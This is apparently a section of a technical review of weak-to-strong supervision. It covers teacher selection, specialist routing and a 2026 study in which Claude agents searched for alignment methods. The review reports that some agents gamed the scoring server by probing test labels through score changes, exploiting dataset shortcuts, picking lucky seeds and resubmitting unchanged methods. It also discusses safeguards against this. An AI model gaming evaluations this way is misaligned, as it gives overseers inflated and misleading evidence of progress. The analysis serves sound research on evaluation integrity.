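All these methods try to find the most accurate teacher or the most accurate labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be the wrong goal. Their argument extends the misfit bound of Charikar and colleagues to several teachers. In the simplest case:

student's error = error after training on correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce

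The rest of the teacher's error disappears in training, which can reverse the ranking of teachers. In the earlier example, both molecules have a true value of 1, and the student has to predict the same value for both.

| | Predictions | Teacher's squared error | Student learns | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second teacher | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

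The first teacher has nine times the error of the second, but its mistakes cancel out, so its student makes no errors. The student of the second teacher learns that teacher's smaller mistake in full.

Unlabelled data can't reveal which teacher is better. If the true value were 1.2 for both molecules, the teachers' and students' predictions wouldn't change, but the second teacher would now produce the perfect student. Li and Cai prove this more generally by constructing two situations that require opposite weightings of the teachers but look identical without correct labels, however much unlabelled data there is. The photographs of the wolf and the husky present the same problem for a single example.

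Fortunately, a few correct labels are enough to choose between teachers. With m teachers and n correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most:

v² × (m − 1) / n

Here v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the labels. With eight teachers, labels of size around 1 and 700 correct answers, the extra error is at most 0.01. The number of correct answers needed doesn't depend on the student's size, because the developer is only choosing between teachers, not teaching the task.

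The proofs assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, such as a linear layer on a frozen model. All the experiments use artificial data. In one, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the teachers' errors had a systematic structure and 0.70 when they didn't. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real models, but Goel and colleagues found that students gain less from teachers similar to themselves, which suggests that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

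A developer can choose a teacher for any kind of student by training one student under each teacher, testing all the students on the same few hundred questions with known answers, and picking the teacher whose student does best. This selects one teacher, or one set of weights, for the whole dataset. To assign teachers by subject, the developer would need known answers in each subject.

### Specialists for language models

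Routing among specialists is already common in language-model training, but the specialists are usually at least as capable as the student. A developer trains separate copies of a model for mathematics, programming and other skills, then merges their abilities into one student model. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject scores each token by how much more or less likely the specialist would have been than the student to write it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that sends each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists, each with 250 billion parameters. A label on the prompt normally determines which specialist is used, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026), which lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with several specialists.

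*MOPD-Router* also tests ways to choose a teacher without such labels. It compares teachers at every token, using the same difference between tuned and untuned log-probabilities as small-model search. It uses a teacher's correction to the student only when the correction points in the same direction as that difference, so that a mathematics specialist influences the student where it is applying its mathematical training.

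Three 4B specialists taught a student of the same size on prompts without subject labels. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

| How the student combined its teachers | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 47.9 |
| More weight to confident teachers | 48.1 |
| More weight to teachers applying their specialty | 53.8 |

Confidence was almost useless for choosing a teacher, so routing by the teachers' own probabilities may not work well. On a dataset with subject labels, the specialty method scored about four points higher than routing by those labels, even though it didn't use them.

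Even correct routing may not be enough. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that a Qwen3.5 student taught by the right specialist for each prompt did no better than one taught by the best single specialist for every prompt. The instruction-following specialist's scores varied several times as much as the mathematics specialist's, so they dominated the student's training. Rescaling each subject's scores improved the results, mostly by reducing the instruction-following specialist's influence.

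Two papers come closer to weak supervision. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), four 4B specialists, each trained on a different task, teach one 8B student. The student also gets a reward from a program that checks its answers, so the method requires tasks with checkable answers. The teachers strengthen only the parts of that reward signal that match what they learned themselves. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a better and a worse small model, adds it to the student's own starting model, and uses the result as the teacher. This method also has a version with several teachers.

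No published study appears to have tested Liu and Alahi's method on language with weak specialists, a stronger student and no correct answers to guide the choice of teacher. Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. A developer could fine-tune copies of a small model on separate school subjects, then have them label questions from all the subjects to train a larger model.

Assigning questions to teachers may be easy, because a chemistry question, for example, is usually recognisable as one. A simple subject classifier could route most questions without consulting the student, and it could supply the p(z|x) term in Liu and Alahi's formula. The student's answers would matter mainly for questions that don't fit clearly into one subject. It is less certain that small specialists outperform a small generalist by enough to make routing worthwhile. The developer can check this first by giving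 the generalist and every specialist a few hundred questions with known subjects and answers. If the right specialist for each question is only slightly more accurate than the generalist, even a perfect router would add little.

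## Testing whether a gain carries over to other data and larger models

Most of the methods so far have been tried on one or two pairs of models and a few familiar datasets. A developer will have different models and data, and some gains won't carry over. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the problem of weak-to-strong supervision to a team of Claude agents. The study compared many methods on the same models and data, then tried some of them elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered almost all of the performance gap on one dataset, but another made no measurable difference to a production model.

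### Three datasets and five baselines

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation of models. There were three tasks, each with two possible answers and two tests:

| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat responses is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
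| Is this mathematical solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The in-distribution test uses new questions from the same source as the training data. A student can do well on it by learning patterns specific to that dataset, such as long answers being rated higher. The out-of-distribution test uses other sources or harder problems, where those patterns may not help. The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a student couldn't score well by rejecting every program for a hard problem.

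They tuned four existing methods as baselines:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which relies on the strong model's own zero-shot answers
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge

A fifth baseline was the untrained strong model with a carefully optimized prompt. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the four methods on the chat data and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

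### Nine agents and 800 hours

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox but could share findings and code with the others. They had no correct labels for the student's training data or the tests. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

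The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own answers. Even then, they nearly tripled the human-tuned baseline's score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. If they each worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours over the seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result shows what a long automated search can find, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude is a better researcher than a person with the same time and freedom.

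Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, which reached PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Two of these methods build on ideas from earlier sections.

### Correcting labels with the strong model's own opinion

The posterior-label method, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness whose reliability varies from question to question. It estimates that reliability, combines the teacher's answer with the strong model's own opinion, and trains the student on the result:

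1. The untrained strong model compares the two responses several times, with different prompts and with the responses in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, which is the log-probability of choosing A minus the log-probability of choosing B.
2. The average margin gives the strong model's opinion, and the spread of the margins shows how stable that opinion is.
3. A small statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on questions of this kind. It uses the teacher's confidence, the margins, and whether the teacher and the strong model agree. No correct labels are available, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's answers if the strong model's opinion is roughly right.
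4. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's opinion and the teacher's answer into a new label.
5. The student trains on the new labels. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and the method calculates the labels again. It does this twice.

Suppose the teacher chooses B. If p is the strong model's probability that A is better, the new label for A is:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

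Here a is how often the teacher chooses B when A is better, and b is how often it chooses B when B is better. If p is 0.7 and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions, then a is 0.4, b is 0.6, and the new label gives A a probability of 0.61, so the strong model's preference for A overrides the teacher's choice of B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to 0.21 and the label still favours B.

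Like other methods that rely on agreement between models, this one can't catch a mistake that the two share, such as a preference for long responses.

### Choosing the labels that fit the student's representation

The overlap-density method, which reached 0.75, leaves the labels alone and selects which ones to use. It takes the strong model's internal representation of each example, before any training, and calculates four scores:

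- whether a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict this example's weak label from the representation
- what share of the most similar examples have the same weak label
- how many similar examples there are nearby
- how close the teacher's confidence is to a moderate level, around 89% for its preferred answer

The last score is higher for moderately confident labels because a very confident label may come from a shortcut and a very uncertain one may be noise. The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two answers. The student then trains on the original weak labels for those examples.

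If nine of an example's ten nearest neighbours share its label, the second score is 0.9. If only two do, the label is more likely to be wrong, and the method will probably drop the example. Unlike the neighbourhood score in *DC-W2S*, this one compares the labels themselves. It still can't detect a mistake the teacher makes across a whole group of similar questions, because the neighbours then have the same wrong label.

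### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on the mathematics and code tasks. They could retune the settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice that of the best human-tuned baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

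The second idea failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate on code than on the other tasks. The posterior-label method also relies on those answers, although the researchers don't say whether it was the idea they tested. A developer could catch this problem before training by measuring the strong model's zero-shot accuracy on a few hundred questions from the new task.

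These results are good evidence that the best method does more than exploit lucky scores on the chat test, because that luck wouldn't help on mathematics. But if the researchers used test scores to retune the settings, the transfer PGRs will be somewhat too high.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and people's judgments of which chat responses were more helpful. The best version improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

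The technical post identifies this as the posterior-label method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, not the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's own summary says that the researchers tried the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise calls it the winning method. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and comes from the people who did the work. If so, there is no published test of the 0.97 method on a production model.

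Wen and colleagues attribute this to the small margins from the first step. On the production data, the base model preferred one response to the other too slightly to correct the teacher's labels. Suppose p is 0.52 instead of 0.7 and the teacher is again right 60% of the time. When the teacher chooses B, the new label gives A a probability of 0.42, close to the 0.40 that the teacher's answer alone would give.

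They suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew because they asked it to choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result also doesn't rule out a small improvement at this scale, since noise could have hidden it.

### How the test set became a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and a test set to measure the version they chose. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

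Reporting the best of many runs can inflate PGR considerably. If repeated runs of one method have scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above their average. When the teacher and the ceiling are ten points apart, that adds 0.25 to the PGR without any improvement in the method. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

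Agents also found ways to get answers without improving the student's judgement. They worked out some test labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score moved. On mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents grouped programs by the model that wrote them and found which groups were more often correct. They also ran the programs on their own tests. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

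Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests. If the most common answer is usually correct in both the original and the new problems, testing on the new ones won't show that a method relies on this pattern. New questions prepared in the same way may allow the same shortcut. Wen and colleagues used chat for the main search because it was the hardest task to game, and they recommend a final test on entirely new datasets.

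### Criticism and follow-up

The code and datasets are public, but no one appears to have independently replicated the 0.97 result. Most of the criticism published since April is about what such a score can prove.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) use the study as an example of agents optimizing a measurable target. They argue that people still have to judge whether the result applies outside the experiment, and may misjudge this without anyone noticing. They expect optimization to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also warn against counting related results as independent evidence. By that argument, success on both chat and mathematics counts for less than two independent confirmations, because the same team prepared both datasets and used the same two models.

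Akhbari (2026) argues in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that the scoring procedure is part of the research system, so a higher score may reflect a weakness in the scoring rather than a better method. Akhbari cites the April study as one of two examples where the gap between the score and true quality can be large.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It shares two authors with the April study but tests a different problem. Claude agents looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). There was no weak teacher, and most methods trained a model on its own outputs. The results therefore can't confirm the April methods, but the experiment has much better protection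 against overfitting.

For each fault, the agents optimized for three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score was closed by a method, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent has to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden throughout the search.

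For every fault, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This supports searching across several datasets from the start, as Wen and colleagues had recommended after their own transfer tests.

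Chen and colleagues still found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They also warn that each winning score is the best of about 150 and is therefore biased upwards.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to correct the same faults in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 points against 158 on a general index of ability. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same kind of audit.

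### A checklist for transfer

Before relying on a reported gain, a developer can run five checks:

1. Test on datasets that nobody used while developing the method, preferably ones that different people prepared in a different way.
2. Repeat the experiment with a second family of models.
3. Repeat it with a larger capability gap.
4. Give the baseline and the strong ceiling the same computation as the new method.
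5. Limit how much the developers can learn from the test score.

An experiment on reward models shows why the first two checks should be run together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others. The teacher and student were Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in one model family, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in the other. The table shows the student's gain over its teacher, in percentage points, after training on HelpSteer3 with and without the auxiliary confidence loss.

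| Test data | Llama, plain | Llama, confidence loss | Qwen, plain | Qwen, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | −2.1 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | +1.5 | +8.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +4.8 | +7.6 | +0.2 | +4.4 |

With the Llama models, plain training works on HelpSteer3 and the confidence loss does harm, but on the other two datasets the confidence loss is much better. With the Qwen models, plain training makes the student worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 and barely helps on the other two. A developer who tested only one model family on one dataset could therefore draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for the others.

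A student can do badly on new data for reasons other than weak labels. Across all the datasets in this experiment, plainly trained students averaged 6.4 points below the strong ceiling on unfamiliar data, but the paper attributes only about 1.2 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the gap would have remained if the students had trained on correct labels from the original dataset. A transfer test should therefore include a strong model trained on those correct labels. Without that comparison, a developer may try to fix the teacher when the problem is the difference between the datasets.

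The paper also proposes a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalizes the student when its internal representations move far from those of the pretrained model. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the gains to 3.6 points on HelpSteer3, 8.2 on Anthropic Helpful and 7.9 on UltraFeedback, and added about 14% to training time in a representative run. With Qwen, the student was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, so even a method designed for transfer needs testing on each new combination of model and dataset.

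For the third check, a developer can keep the student and use weaker teachers, or keep the teacher and use larger students. Testing three or more gaps between teacher and student is better than testing two, because the trend shows whether the method is likely to fail at the size that matters. If PGR falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.3 as the student grows, the average of 0.57 hides the decline. Some methods may also improve with size. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, but think these might work with more capable ones.

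Methods should be compared using equal computation because some of the agents' methods were elaborate. The one that reached a PGR of 0.93 trained 16 students and averaged their predictions, which often improves accuracy whatever the training method. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, one plainly trained student scores 64%, and the new method scores 75%. The new method seems to raise PGR from 0.20 to 0.75. But if averaging 16 plainly trained students gives 67%, the fair baseline is 0.35 and the gain is 0.40 instead of 0.55. The ceiling should be measured with the same averaging. Chen and colleagues gave every method about 30 minutes of training on one processor, which makes their methods easier to compare with each other.

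### Limiting what the test score reveals

The simplest arrangement for the last check uses three sets of data. Developers can use the first as often as they like, the second only to choose between a few leading methods, and the third only to report the result. Chen and colleagues did this when choosing which methods to try on larger models. They used the hidden benchmark to pick from the leading methods, then tested the one they chose with a separate behavioural audit.

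If developers need more frequent feedback, they can reduce the information in each reply. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models while learning only whether each submission beat the best so far. Because the replies contain so little information, it is possible to limit how far the measured accuracy can be from the true accuracy:

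error ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of test questions, N is the number of sequences of replies the agent could have received, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. In the paper's example, an agent makes up to 50 submissions on 5,000 questions, and the search stops after seven improvements. The first model counts as the first improvement, where N is 1. By the seventh, N is about 14 million. With 95% confidence that all seven limits hold, the limit grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The limit holds however the agent uses the replies, as long as the agent has no other access to the test data.

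A limit of 4.7 points is still wide for measuring PGR, since it corresponds to 0.24 if the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart. A fresh test set is therefore still useful at the end. But the restriction seems to do little harm, because agents given these one-word answers did at least as well as agents given full scores on tasks that included modelling human preferences.

Bertran and colleagues also propose a test for methods that already exist. One model summarizes the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent receives only this prompt and the training data, and tries to reproduce the result. It can usually reproduce a real improvement, because a capable agent can fill in the routine details. Lucky seeds and memorized test answers don't fit into such a short description. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize their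 scores by any means, the test identified every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest results.

Their ordinary agents, which could not see the validation data, overfitted very little even with full scores. Earlier studies of heavily used benchmarks also found that most improvements carried over to new test sets. Repeated testing therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate a result such as 0.97, but a fresh test is needed to check whether it holds.

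### What the April study did not test

The April study did not test debate, easy-to-hard training with reliable labels, small-model search or assignment among specialised teachers. Its critic-training baseline is the closest to debate, but it trained one model to help the judge instead of training two to argue against each other. The code task used easier problems for training and harder ones for testing, but the weak teacher supplied the training labels. There was only one teacher, so the study could not test assignment among specialists. Every task was a choice between two answers, so there was no long response for a pair of small models to steer.

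A developer could test three of the four methods fairly directly with the published datasets. For debate, two copies of the 4B model could argue over each chat comparison before the 0.5B teacher labels it. For easy-to-hard training, the developer could train the 4B model on correct labels for the easier programs and test it on the harder ones. For routing, separate 0.5B teachers for chat, mathematics and code could label a mixture of all three tasks. Small-model search would need a task in which the model writes its own answers, such as solving the mathematics problems instead of judging solutions to them.
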